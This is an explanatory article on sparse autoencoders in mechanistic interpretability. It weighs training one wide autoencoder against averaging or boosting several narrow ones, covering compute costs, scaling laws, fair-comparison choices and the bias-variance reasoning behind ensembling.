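# Combining several small interpretability models versus training one large one

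## What a sparse autoencoder is and what the choice involves

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, to break that activity into parts that people can interpret. SAEs are a tool in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network computes its outputs. By mid-2024, researchers had trained them on commercial models such as Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet and OpenAI's GPT-4.

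Training an SAE takes computing power roughly in proportion to its size times the number of training steps. Someone with a fixed budget can train one large SAE, or train several small ones and combine their outputs. Statisticians have combined models for decades, and doing so often improves predictions. But an SAE's output is only an imperfect copy of something the researcher already had. Researchers use SAEs for the parts they find while making that copy, and a method that makes the copy more accurate may not improve those parts.

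### Activations, and why single neurons are hard to read

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At every layer, it represents each token as a long list of numbers called the token's activation. One can picture this list as an arrow in a space with one dimension for each number. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) often work on the residual stream. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes this stream as a shared channel, where each layer reads the running total and adds its own result.

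Few neurons in large language models seem to stand for a single concept, such as legal citations or French, so it is hard to interpret an activation by reading it one neuron, that is, one number, at a time. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a neuron that fires for city names, date formats, programming tokens and proper names, depending on context. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic. Individual entries in the residual stream are even harder to interpret, because nothing in the architecture singles them out. One could rotate the whole coordinate system and preserve the computation.

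A common explanation is superposition, the idea that a network stores more features than it has dimensions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage et al., 2022) demonstrates this in a tiny network with five features and two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four of them as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, spread out like the corners of a pentagon. Five directions in a plane cannot all be at right angles, so each active feature looks faintly like some of the others, which the paper calls interference. Rare features are seldom active together, so the network gains more from storing extra features than it loses to interference.

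An underlying feature is a direction in activation space that researchers assume the language model uses. If superposition holds, these directions outnumber the neurons and don't align with individual ones. Superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models. Barez and colleagues point out that polysemantic neurons can arise without superposition, and that SAEs and related methods can find interpretable directions even when superposition is absent.

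### The equations

An SAE has two halves. The encoder turns an activation $x$, a vector of $n$ numbers, into $m$ new numbers, nearly all of them zero. The decoder turns those back into an approximation $\hat{x}$ of the original. In the notation of Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*:

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

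Each of the $m$ hidden units is a latent. Row $i$ of the matrix $W_{\text{enc}}$ is the encoder vector of latent $i$, and multiplying it with $x$ measures how strongly the activation matches what the latent detects. The vector $b_{\text{enc}}$ holds one adjustable offset, or bias, per latent. The function $\sigma$ sets most of the results to zero, and what remains is the latent's value, $f_i(x)$. Column $i$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the latent's decoder vector $d_i$, the direction it writes back, and $b_{\text{dec}}$ is a constant vector that the decoder always adds. Written out, the reconstruction is a weighted sum of decoder vectors plus a bias:

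$$\hat{x} = b_{\text{dec}} + f_1(x)\,d_1 + f_2(x)\,d_2 + \dots + f_m(x)\,d_m$$

The full set of decoder vectors is called the dictionary. Many papers call the latents "features", but a latent is part of the SAE and may not match an underlying feature of the language model. It also may not correspond to a concept, meaning a property of the text that a person can name.

Training adjusts the matrices and biases to make the following loss small, on average over a large stock of activations:

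$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda\, S(f(x))$$

The first term is the squared length of the reconstruction error. In the second, $S$ measures how far the code is from sparse, and $\lambda$ sets how much weight that measure gets. In the classic version, $S$ is the sum of the latent values (the L1 penalty). Training uses no human labels, so any concepts that emerge are a by-product of rebuilding activations from few pieces. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) explains that an SAE without the sparsity term could reconstruct its input without separating anything meaningful, while too high a $\lambda$ throws information away. The L1 penalty can also be lowered without making the code any sparser, because halving every latent value and doubling every decoder vector halves the penalty but leaves the reconstruction unchanged. The usual remedy is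 to hold every decoder vector at length one.

Three kinds of SAE are common in the literature, and they differ mainly in $\sigma$. A ReLU SAE sets negative results to zero and uses the L1 penalty to shrink the rest. A TopK SAE keeps the $k$ largest results for each token, zeroes the rest and needs no penalty. A JumpReLU SAE zeroes every result below a threshold it learns separately for each latent, and it is trained with a penalty on the number of active latents.

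### An example by hand

Suppose a ReLU SAE with three latents encodes the two-entry activation $x = (5, 4)$. Every encoder bias is −0.5, and the decoder bias is $(0.5, 0)$.

| Latent | Encoder vector | Match with $x$ | After bias | Latent value | Decoder vector | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, −0.75) | 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 | (1, 0) | (1.5, 0) |
| 2 | (0, 1.25) | 5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | (0.6, 0.8) | (2.7, 3.6) |
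| 3 | (−0.6, 0.8) | 0.2 | −0.3 | 0 | (−0.6, 0.8) | (0, 0) |

Two latents are active. Their contributions and the decoder bias add up to $(4.7, 3.6)$, which misses the true activation by $(0.3, 0.4)$. The squared error is 0.09 + 0.16 = 0.25. With $\lambda = 0.05$, the penalty is 0.05 × (1.5 + 4.5) = 0.3, so the loss is 0.55. If latent 1 fires on legal citations and latent 2 on French, the SAE has turned a pair of numbers into a claim a person can check, that this token is in French text and involves a legal citation. Nobody could read that from the first entry of $x$ alone, because both latents contribute to it.

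Latent 3's raw match of 0.2 is a false match caused by interference, because its direction overlaps with the other two. The bias removes it, but a bias of that kind also subtracts 0.5 from a latent that should fire. Rajamanoharan and colleagues give this as the reason for moving away from plain ReLU. With the same vectors and no biases, a TopK SAE with $k = 2$ or a JumpReLU SAE with thresholds of 0.5 would keep the 2 and the 5, drop the 0.2, and return $(5, 4)$ exactly.

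### Width, L0 and the other measures

The width of an SAE is its number of latents, $m$. Its L0 is the average number of latents active on one token. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) describes three SAEs trained on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents, all with an L0 below 300. Width can overstate how many latents an SAE actually uses, since about 65% of the latents in the largest one did not fire once in a sample of ten million tokens. The share of such dead latents depends partly on technique. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) describes a TopK SAE trained on GPT-4 with 16 million latents, of which only 7% were dead.

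For reconstruction there are two standard measures. Mean squared error (MSE) is the squared length of the error, averaged over the $N$ tokens of a test set. It depends on how large a model's activations happen to be, and so means little across models. Explained variance corrects for this by comparing the SAE with the laziest possible guess, which is to answer every time with the average activation $\bar{x}$:

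$$\text{MSE} = \frac{1}{N}\sum \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2, \qquad \text{explained variance} = 1 - \frac{\sum \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2}{\sum \lVert x - \bar{x} \rVert^2}$$

A value of 1 means a perfect copy, and 0 means the copy is no better than using the average activation. Some authors compute the ratio for each entry of the activation and then average, which gives slightly different figures. *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (Gadgil, Lin and Lee, 2026) reports an MSE of 17.9 for an SAE on one small language model and 472 for an SAE on another, although the two explained nearly the same share of the variance (94.6% and 94.8%).

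The last term is the seed, the number that fixes a training run's random choices, especially the initial weights. The main reason to train the same SAE more than once is that runs differing only in their seed can produce substantially different dictionaries.

### One wide SAE or eight narrow ones

The choice is between a single SAE with $8m$ latents, called the expanded SAE, and an ensemble of eight SAEs with $m$ latents each. Gadgil and colleagues settled on eight because most of their measures had begun to level off by then, and the rest of the comparison doesn't depend on that number. One can train the eight separately, with different seeds, and average their reconstructions (naive bagging), or train them one after another, each on the error left by the earlier ones, and add their outputs (boosting).

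Either way, the researcher has $8m$ latents to examine, and the total number of adjustable weights is almost the same. The approaches differ in how the latents affect one another during training. In the expanded SAE, all $8m$ latents train together to reduce a single shared error, so a second latent for a direction already covered reduces that error little. Eight separate SAEs train independently, so several of them may use latents for the same common concepts. In boosting, each new SAE trains on what the earlier ones failed to reconstruct but cannot change them.

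### Three meanings of "better"

Which option is better depends on what the SAE is for, and there are three answers in use.

Lower reconstruction error is the easiest goal to measure but the furthest from what people want. Templeton and colleagues call their training loss only a proxy for interpretable latents that explain the model's behaviour. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide SAE with one active latent per token could copy every activation perfectly by having a latent for each possible activation, yet would reveal no structure. This matters for the present choice because both options add latents, which makes accurate copying easier. Even a low error can come with a large loss in performance. When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations with their largest SAE's reconstructions, the model predicted text about as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing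 power.

Someone who wants to understand the model will care more about whether the concepts are clear and reproducible. A concept is clear if the texts on which its latent fires share a property that a short description captures, and the description does not fit other texts equally well. It is reproducible if another run with a different seed finds the same latent. Both criteria are substitutes for checking the dictionary against the true features. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, note that this check is possible only on synthetic data, where the experimenter has planted the features. Two runs can also make the same mistake, and the survey adds that a latent's recurrence does not by itself validate its meaning.

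The third standard is success on a practical task, such as detecting a topic, removing a bias from a classifier or steering what a model writes. This standard is the hardest to dispute, but a result on one task may not hold for others.

A single SAE can do well on one of these standards and poorly on another. Gao and colleagues found that allowing more active latents per token made latents harder to describe by the word patterns that trigger them. It also made it easier to find a latent that tracked a known property such as sentiment, until the number of active latents grew very large. Barez and colleagues conclude that, across SAE designs, a better trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction does not reliably improve results on tasks.

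Gadgil and colleagues compared one wide SAE with an averaged ensemble of eight narrow ones, and neither was better on every measure. On Pythia-160M, a small open language model, the wide SAE explained 98.7% of the variance and the ensemble 92.9%. The ensemble's latents were more reproducible. Each latent was scored by how closely its direction matched the nearest latent in other runs, where 1 is a perfect match, and the ensemble averaged 0.73 against 0.20 for the wide SAE. Some of that gap may be due to the method of measurement, since each ensemble latent was compared with latents from 32 separately trained SAEs and each wide-SAE latent with those from only four, though each of those four was eight times as wide. Results on practical tasks, which used the smaller Pythia-70M, were also mixed. The ensemble did worse than the wide SAE at removing gender cues from a classifier of professions,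 on all four pairs of professions tested. It had a higher average at telling good product reviews from bad ones with a single latent, 63.1% correct against 60.0%, but that difference was well within the spread between runs.

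## Making the comparison fair: compute, width and sparsity

Gadgil and colleagues gave the expanded SAE and the ensemble the same number of latents. Two options with equal numbers of latents can still differ in how much computing they need, how many latents are active on each token, and how much work it takes to label the results. The choice of which quantity to hold equal can decide which option wins.

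### What training costs

Researchers usually measure computing cost in floating-point operations, meaning single additions or multiplications. Multiplying a vector by a matrix with $n \times m$ entries takes $nm$ multiplications and about as many additions, so $2nm$ operations. Training an SAE takes six products of this size for each token. The encoder and the decoder account for one each. The other four compute gradients, which tell the optimiser how to change the weights: one for the encoder matrix, one for the decoder matrix, one for the latent values, and one for a bias that many SAEs subtract from the activation before encoding it. For $T$ training tokens, the total is

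$$C \approx 6 \times 2nm \times T = 12\,n\,m\,T$$

*Efficient Dictionary Learning with Switch Sparse Autoencoders* (Mudide, Engels and colleagues, 2024) reaches the same figure by applying a rule of thumb for neural networks, six operations per weight per token, to an SAE with about $2nm$ weights.

Training eight narrow SAEs on the same tokens takes $8 \times 12nmT$ operations, the same as the $12n(8m)T$ needed to train one SAE eight times as wide. For Gemma 2-2B, a small open model from Google, Gadgil and colleagues used activations of 2,304 numbers, a base SAE with 16,128 latents and 800 million tokens. Training the base SAE therefore takes about $3.6 \times 10^{17}$ operations, and training either the expanded SAE or eight base SAEs takes about $2.9 \times 10^{18}$.

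Boosting takes more computation than bagging because the earlier SAEs must be run to find the error they leave for the next one. Running one SAE forward takes $4nm$ operations per token. The second SAE needs one such pass, the third needs two and the eighth needs seven, which makes 28 passes or $112nm$. Training the eight SAEs themselves takes $96nm$, so boosting needs about 2.2 times the arithmetic of bagging. Gadgil and colleagues' algorithm reruns every earlier SAE on every token in this way. Saving the leftover errors after each round would take only seven passes in all and cut the extra arithmetic to 29% of bagging's total, but the 800 million saved vectors for Gemma 2-2B would fill about 3.7 terabytes at two bytes per number.

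### What the formula leaves out

The formula omits the compute needed to produce the activations. A language model needs roughly two operations per weight to process a token, so running the lower 12 of Gemma 2-2B's 26 layers takes about 1.9 billion operations per token, compared with 0.45 billion to train the base SAE on the resulting activations. If eight narrow SAEs train side by side on the same activations, Gemma processes each token only once, as it does for the expanded SAE, but if each narrow SAE runs Gemma afresh, Gemma processes each token eight times.

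Narrow SAEs can also be trained on fewer distinct activations. In *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data*, Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov (2026) trained SAEs on the open model Llama-3.1 8B for 1.28 billion tokens each, varying how many of those tokens were distinct. An SAE with about 16,000 latents came within half a percentage point of its best explained variance with 20 million distinct activations, each used 64 times. One with about 128,000 latents needed 160 million. Eight narrow SAEs could therefore share a store of activations one-eighth the size of what a wide SAE needs (153 gigabytes against 1.2 terabytes for Llama). Koriagin and colleagues did not test ensembles, though. One risk is that none of the eight SAEs could learn about anything missing from the shared store, however often its activations were repeated.

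Since nearly all latent values are zero, specialised software can skip nearly all the arithmetic in most of the six products. Gao and colleagues wrote routines that do this for TopK SAEs. Only the encoder's forward product is still computed in full, which in theory cuts compute by a factor of up to six. *Kronecker Factorization Improves Efficiency and Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) estimates that the encoder's compute in a forward pass grows with $nm$ and the decoder's only with $nk$, where $k$ is the number of active latents, so the encoder accounts for most of the compute. Bagging and the expanded SAE benefit about equally. Boosting falls further behind, because the encoders of all the earlier SAEs still have to run in full. Counting only encoder passes, eight boosted SAEs need 1 + 2 + … + 8 = 36 and eight bagged SAEs need 8, so boosting's compute relative to bagging's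 rises from 2.2 times to 4.5 times.

Someone with eight chips can train eight bagged SAEs in the time it takes to train one, without any communication between the chips. Boosted SAEs must be trained one after another. A wide SAE can be split across chips, but the chips must exchange data at every step. In a TopK SAE, for example, this is needed to find which latents are the largest overall.

### Measured times

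Gadgil and colleagues timed training on a single H100, a data-centre chip from Nvidia, and inference, meaning a forward pass through the finished SAE or ensemble, on an older A100. These are their figures for Gemma 2-2B, next to the arithmetic from the formula:

| Option | Operations | Training time | Time per forward pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base SAE | 0.36 × 10¹⁸ | 11 h 07 min | 0.30 s |
| Expanded SAE | 2.9 × 10¹⁸ | 59 h 41 min | 0.34 s |
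| Naive bagging, 8 SAEs | 2.9 × 10¹⁸ | 88 h 56 min | 1.40 s |
| Boosting, 8 SAEs | 6.2 × 10¹⁸ | 125 h 26 min | 1.63 s |

Bagging took 49% longer than the expanded SAE for the same arithmetic. It took exactly eight times as long as the base SAE, so the eight runs evidently saved no time by sharing work. If a run's time has a fixed part and a part proportional to width, the first two rows imply that the base SAE's time was about 4.2 fixed hours plus 6.9 hours that grow with width. Bagging would then match the expanded SAE if it needed the fixed hours only once instead of eight times. Another possible reason for the gap is that chips handle one large multiplication more efficiently than several small ones. The gap also depends on the model. It was 55% on Pythia-160M but only about 4% on Pythia-70M.

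Boosting took 41% longer than bagging, much less than the 2.2 times the formula predicts, probably because the extra work is all forward passes, with no weights to update. At inference, both ensembles were four to five times slower than the expanded SAE, but the measurements are very noisy (the expanded SAE took 0.34 seconds, with a 95% margin of 0.55 seconds). A second or so per batch matters little when studying a few thousand texts, but it could matter when monitoring a model in constant use.

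Counting operations can also underestimate training time. Bistras and Johnson (2026), in *The Router Already Knows*, studied a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of its many sub-networks. They gave each sub-network its own small dictionary, so each token was checked against a sixteenth as many latents as in a wider design with the same number of weights. Training still took 10% to 16% more chip time.

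### How error falls with compute and width

Researchers have fitted scaling laws to SAEs, formulas that predict reconstruction error from the resources spent. Gao and colleagues did this in 2024 for TopK SAEs on GPT-4, in two ways. They first trained SAEs of many sizes to the lowest error possible for a given amount of compute, and found that error fell as a power of compute. They then trained each SAE until it stopped improving, and fitted the final error to the width $m$ and the number of active latents $k$:

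$$L(m,k) = e^{-0.50 + 0.26\ln k - 0.017\ln m - 0.042\ln k\,\ln m} + e^{-1.32 - 0.085\ln k}$$

Here $L$ is one minus the explained variance. Widening the SAE shrinks the first term but does not affect the second, which is a floor.

They also warned against using such curves to choose a width. They called it unfair to compare MSE across widths, because extra latents make accurate reconstruction easier, and described training for the lowest error per unit of compute as "arguably unprincipled". The warning applies directly to comparing a base SAE with an ensemble of eight. It is less of a problem when the ensemble is compared with an expanded SAE that has the same number of latents, though the two may still use those latents very differently.

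Later work suggests that the value of extra width depends on the activations the SAE reconstructs. In *The Geometric Wall*, Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) fitted the law separately to every layer of two Gemma 2 models, using 844 published SAEs. Error fell most slowly with width in the middle and final layers, where the activations lie on more strongly curved surfaces that a few straight directions approximate poorly. Gadgil and colleagues ran their Gemma comparison at one of these middle layers (layer 12 of 26), so a wide SAE might do relatively better at another layer. The evidence is imperfect because the wider SAEs also had different training budgets.

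Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) model a related problem in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*. If the language model stores something as a curve or surface rather than a single direction, an SAE can keep lowering its error by assigning more latents to that one curve or surface, and may never learn rarer features. The error would fall whether the SAE was doing this or learning new features.

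### Four ways to match

Matching the number of latents is the most common choice, and it can give the opposite answer to matching compute. Mudide and colleagues tested an SAE made of several small ones, with a router that sends each activation to just one of them. With the same compute per token as an ordinary TopK SAE, it could hold several times as many latents and reconstructed activations better. When the two had the same number of latents, it used far less compute but reconstructed activations worse, partly because 5% to 10% of its latents were near-copies of others. Bistras and Johnson addressed this ambiguity with two controls, one with the same number of weights as their design and one with the same number of latents to check per token. Their design beat both, but the control matched on weights came closer in one task and the control matched on latents came closer in another.

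When a bagged ensemble and an expanded SAE have the same number of latents and train on the same number of tokens, they use the same amount of arithmetic. Boosting uses about twice as much, so an expanded SAE given the same arithmetic could train on about twice as many tokens. It might need the extra tokens, because Gao and colleagues found that the number of tokens an SAE needs before it stops improving grows roughly as width to the power 0.6 or 0.65. An SAE eight times as wide therefore needs 3.5 to 3.9 times as many. Koriagin and colleagues' results suggest that stopping early does only modest harm at the sizes used for Gemma. In single runs, going from 640 million to 1.28 billion tokens raised explained variance by 0.9 percentage points for their widest SAE and 0.1 for their narrowest. A gain of that size would not have closed the 2.6-point lead that bagging had over the expanded SAE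 on Gemma.

L0 probably matters most for reconstruction, and it is easy to overlook. Eight SAEs with 32 active latents each have 256 active latents between them. Gao and colleagues' formula gives a sense of what that is worth:

| Width | Active latents | Predicted error |
|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 32 | 0.51 |
| 131,072 | 32 | 0.42 |
| 16,384 | 256 | 0.39 |
| 131,072 | 256 | 0.30 |

Increasing the number of active latents eightfold lowers the error slightly more than increasing the width eightfold. If the expanded SAE kept the base SAE's L0, the ensemble would therefore have a large advantage unrelated to ensembling. Gadgil and colleagues avoided this by matching the expanded SAE's L0 to that of the boosted ensemble. They could not match it to that of the bagged ensemble, because the expanded SAE could not reach an L0 that high even with a very small sparsity penalty.

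Matching L0 upwards can make high explained variance weak evidence of a good dictionary, because reconstruction becomes trivial as the number of active latents approaches the number of dimensions. Gao and colleagues limit their law to small $k$ for this reason. On Pythia-160M, each base SAE had 128 active latents, so an ensemble of eight had 1,024, while the activation had only 768 dimensions. One could instead match downwards by giving each narrow SAE an eighth of the expanded SAE's L0.

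Labelling effort may be the real limit for someone who wants to understand a model. At one minute per latent, a person would need about 2,150 hours to label the 129,024 latents of either Gemma option, so in practice a language model does most of the labelling. Gadgil and colleagues report training hours but not labelling hours. If the researcher can label only a fixed number of latents, duplicates count against the ensemble because they use up several labels on one concept. Duplicates can also do harm in practical tasks. The wide SAE can be trimmed to the number of latents the researcher can label. *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) extends Gao and colleagues' law to predict the error when one reorders a wide SAE's latents and keeps only the first n. However, the latents that help reconstruction most may not be the ones worth labelling.

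### Reading a published comparison

- What did the authors hold equal, and would the result survive holding something else equal?
- What is the L0 of the whole ensemble, and is it well below the number of dimensions in the activation?
- Did the wide SAE get enough tokens and its own learning rate (the size of each training step)? Gao and colleagues found that the largest workable rate falls with the square root of width, so eight times the width calls for about a third of the rate.
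- Do the training times include producing the activations, and did the ensemble's members share them?
- How many layers and seeds did the authors test?
- If the claim rests on lower error, is there separate evidence that the latents are better?

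## When averaging several models beats enlarging one

With equal budgets, whether to average $J$ small models or train one model $J$ times as large depends on how much of a small model's error comes from its random seed. Averaging reduces the error that varies between seeds but not the error common to all of them. A larger model can reduce both.

### The rule

Suppose several SAEs train on the same data and differ only in their seeds. For an activation $x$, the SAE with seed $s$ returns the reconstruction $\hat{x}_s$. Let $\mu$ be the average of these reconstructions over endlessly many seeds. The error of one SAE then splits into two parts:

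$$x - \hat{x}_s = (x - \mu) + (\mu - \hat{x}_s)$$

The first part is the same for every seed. The second averages to zero over seeds, so the cross term disappears when one squares the sum and takes the average. Averaging over test tokens as well gives

$$\mathbb{E}\lVert x - \hat{x}_s \rVert^2 = \mathbb{E}\lVert x - \mu \rVert^2 + \mathbb{E}\lVert \hat{x}_s - \mu \rVert^2 = B + V$$

$B$ is the bias (unrelated to the offsets in an SAE's equations) and $V$ is the variance. All the seeds share the same training data, so any error the data cause counts as bias.

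Averaging $J$ reconstructions does not move $\mu$, so $B$ stays as it was. The deviations from $\mu$ are independent and partly cancel, which divides their expected squared length by $J$. The expected squared error of the average is therefore $B + V/J$. If the larger model has error $L_{\text{large}}$, averaging wins when $B + V/J < L_{\text{large}}$, or equivalently when

$$V\left(1 - \frac{1}{J}\right) > (B + V) - L_{\text{large}}$$

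The left side is the error that averaging removes, and the right side is the error that enlarging one model removes. Averaging two models removes half of $V$ and averaging eight removes seven eighths, but averaging removes none of $B$. A researcher who has gained little from the first few models will therefore gain little from adding more.

Two training runs are enough for a rough estimate of $V$, because the expected squared distance between two independent reconstructions is $2V$. We can then predict the error of an ensemble of any size from $V$ and the two runs' average error. The right side of the rule is harder to estimate because it requires a larger model or a scaling law. The rule applies only to averaging, not to boosting, which adds outputs together and so can also reduce bias.

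### When the members share errors

Seeds are not always fully independent. Members may share part of their training, for example, to save compute. Yang, Miao and Bordelon (2026), in *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining*, give a form of the rule that covers this case. Let $C_{\text{self}}$ be the expected squared error of one member, and $C_{\text{cross}}$ the expected product of two different members' errors on the same input. Squaring the average of $J$ errors produces $J^2$ products. Of these, $J$ pair a member with itself and $J(J-1)$ pair two different members, so the ensemble's error is

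$$C_{\text{cross}} + \frac{C_{\text{self}} - C_{\text{cross}}}{J}$$

With independent seeds, $C_{\text{cross}}$ equals $B$ and the error follows the earlier formula. If the members' deviations from $\mu$ have correlation $\rho$, then $C_{\text{cross}}$ rises to $B + \rho V$, and the error becomes $B + \rho V + (1-\rho)V/J$. Averaging does not reduce the shared part of the variance, $\rho V$, so it behaves like bias.

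Here are four invented cases with $J = 8$:

| $B$ | $V$ | Correlation | One small model | Eight averaged | One large model | Lower error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 0 | 10 | 3 | 4 | Ensemble |
| 8 | 2 | 0 | 10 | 8.25 | 6 | Large model |
| 4 | 6 | 0 | 10 | 4.75 | 4.75 | Neither |
| 2 | 8 | 0.5 | 10 | 6.5 | 4 | Large model |

The small model has the same error in every row, so its error alone cannot settle the choice.

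### Image classifiers

Researchers have compared averaging with enlarging mostly on ordinary networks. *When Ensembling Smaller Models is More Efficient than Single Large Models* (Kondratyuk, Tan and colleagues, 2020) compared image classifiers by accuracy and by the number of operations needed to run them. The classifiers came from EfficientNet, a family of networks that increase in size from b0. Ensembles of b0 networks gave a much worse trade-off between accuracy and operations than a single b1. However, an ensemble of two b3 networks was more accurate than one b4 and needed fewer operations.

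Wang, Kondratyuk and colleagues (2020), in *Wisdom of Committees*, found the same pattern among larger EfficientNet networks. Two B5 networks matched the accuracy of one B7 while using 20.5 billion operations instead of 37 billion. Among MobileNetV2 networks, which are built to be small, single models did better than ensembles. Wang and colleagues suggest that error comes mostly from bias in small networks and mostly from variance in large ones. That fits the rule, but they did not measure either quantity.

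Kondratyuk and colleagues also used an automated search to look for ensembles whose members had different architectures. Copies of the best single architecture, trained from different seeds, did better than these mixed ensembles, so variety did not make up for using less accurate members.

### A theory that predicts a tie

Random-feature models are networks whose hidden units are fixed at random, so training adjusts only the output weights. They are simple enough to analyse exactly, and in most of the exact results, one larger model performs at least as well as an average of several smaller ones.

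In *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization*, Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss (2025) studied models with more features than training examples and almost no penalty on large weights. They proved that the average of infinitely many such models makes exactly the same predictions as a single infinitely wide one. A small model and a large model therefore have the same bias. The variance of one model is roughly inversely proportional to its number of features, so a model $J$ times as wide has a variance of about $V/J$, the same as an ensemble of $J$ (the third row of the table). Among small neural networks trained on 12,000 housing records, ensembles and single networks of equal total size also performed about the same.

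*No Free Lunch From Random Feature Ensembles* (2024) proves that, for a fixed total number of features, a single model achieves the lowest error if the penalty on large weights is set to its best value. The penalty reduces variance, as averaging does, so a well-tuned large model has less variance left for averaging to remove.

Whether averaging beats enlarging also depends on the amount of data. Bordelon, Atanasov and Pehlevan (2024), in *A Dynamical Model of Neural Scaling Laws*, found that widening a random-feature model lowers both bias and variance while ensembling lowers only variance, so widening is the better use of a fixed amount of compute. In their theory, when every training example is new, only model size and training time limit the bias. Yang and colleagues extended this work to models that see the same examples repeatedly. In their main case, where the number of adjustable weights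 equals the number of examples, a single model's variance keeps growing late in training, but averaging suppresses it, and the error the members share stays bounded. In simulations that started from models with half as many weights as examples, ensembling beat widening once the budget was large.

All these theories leave out feature learning, in which training adjusts the hidden units. Real networks and SAEs learn their features during training, so the random-feature results may not carry over to them.

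### Language models with too little text

The strongest recent evidence for ensembles comes from language models that must reuse scarce text. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) asked how well language models could perform with 200 million tokens of web text and no limit on compute. They measured loss in nats per token, where a drop of 0.1 means the model gives the correct next token about 10% more probability, as a geometric average.

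They first made the single models as strong as they could. For each of four sizes, from 150 million to 1.4 billion parameters (weights), they tuned the learning rate, the number of passes over the text and the weight decay, a penalty that pulls weights towards zero. The larger models needed about 30 times the usual weight decay. With $N$ in billions of parameters, the tuned losses followed

$$L(N) = \frac{0.05}{N^{1.02}} + 3.43$$

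so ever larger single models would approach a loss of 3.43. Kim and colleagues then kept the size at 300 million parameters and averaged the models' logits, the scores that a model converts into probabilities. As they added members, the loss approached 3.34, and the remaining gap shrank roughly in proportion to $1/J$. Three members were already enough to beat the 3.43 limit.

The best settings for a large ensemble differed from the best settings for one model. With more passes over the text and less weight decay, each model overfitted more, but the ensemble's limit fell to 3.27. These settings increase variance and reduce bias, which helps if averaging then removes the variance. Increasing both the size and the number of members gave an estimated limit of 3.17. These limits are extrapolations, although the single-model limit varied by no more than 0.02 across three seeds.

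The size of each model in the ensemble still mattered, since even an infinitely large ensemble of 150-million-parameter models would not reach the single models' 3.43. As with the image classifiers, the smallest models apparently had too much bias for averaging to help enough.

Yang and colleagues found a similar advantage at smaller scale. They trained on 100 million tokens for up to 40 passes and compared four-member ensembles with single models of the same total size. The ensembles' losses were 0.12 to 0.20 nats lower. Their test was less demanding than Kim and colleagues' because they didn't use weight decay to limit overfitting, though they scored each model at its best point in training.

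Ensembling starts to pay only when compute is very plentiful for the amount of text. Baron, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling*, fitted a scaling law in which the benefit of $J$ members is proportional to a power of $1 - 1/J$, a close relative of the left side of the rule. For a text of $U$ tokens, two models become a better investment than one when the compute exceeds about

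$$1.4 \times 10^4 \times U^{1.9}$$

operations. For 100 million tokens this is $2.2 \times 10^{19}$ operations. A conventional single pass over that text, with the common allowance of 20 tokens per parameter, would take about $3 \times 10^{15}$, some 7,000 times less. Below the threshold, a larger model or more passes is the better purchase. Four times as much text raises the threshold about 14-fold.

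### Compressing an ensemble into one model

Running an ensemble of eight models takes eight times as much compute as running one of its members. Distillation reduces this by training a single model, the student, to imitate the ensemble. Kim and colleagues used an ensemble of eight 300-million-parameter models to generate text, then trained a new 300-million-parameter model on a mixture of that text and the original. The best ordinary model of that size had a loss of 3.57, and the ensemble had a loss of 3.32. The student reached 3.36, keeping 83% of the ensemble's improvement with an eighth of the compute needed to run it.

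The ensemble may not explain all of the improvement. When Kim and colleagues used a single 300-million-parameter model as the teacher, the student still reached about 3.43, more than half the improvement. They cite Allen-Zhu and Li's theory that imitating one model is a hidden form of ensembling, because the student combines what the teacher learned with what its own seed leads it to learn. *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026) gives some support to this theory. Ensembles of students that had each learned from a single teacher had no better limit than ensembles of ordinary models, whereas training the members on rephrased versions of the original text improved the limit by at least 0.12.

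Distilling the averaged reconstruction of several SAEs into a single new one would probably help little. A language model's training text shows only which token came next, so an ensemble's probabilities give the student model extra information. An SAE already has the exact activation as its target, and the ensemble's reconstruction is a less accurate copy of it. The new SAE would also have to learn a new dictionary, when researchers usually want to keep the old ones.

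### Language models with plenty of text

Most language models train on far more text, and there the larger model usually still wins. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, studied several families of public models and a family of small models that they trained themselves. They split the average member's avoidable loss, meaning its loss above the unpredictability of the text itself, into two parts:

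$$\underbrace{\text{average member loss} - \text{ensemble loss}}_{\text{visible}} \; + \; \underbrace{\text{ensemble loss} - \text{unavoidable loss}}_{\text{invisible}}$$

The visible part of the error is the members' disagreement, which equals the improvement from combining them, $V(1 - 1/J)$ in the rule. The invisible part is the error that remains after combining. For a large ensemble, this is essentially the error that all members share. Comparing their predictions cannot reveal it, because eight models that confidently make the same mistake agree just as closely as eight models that are right.

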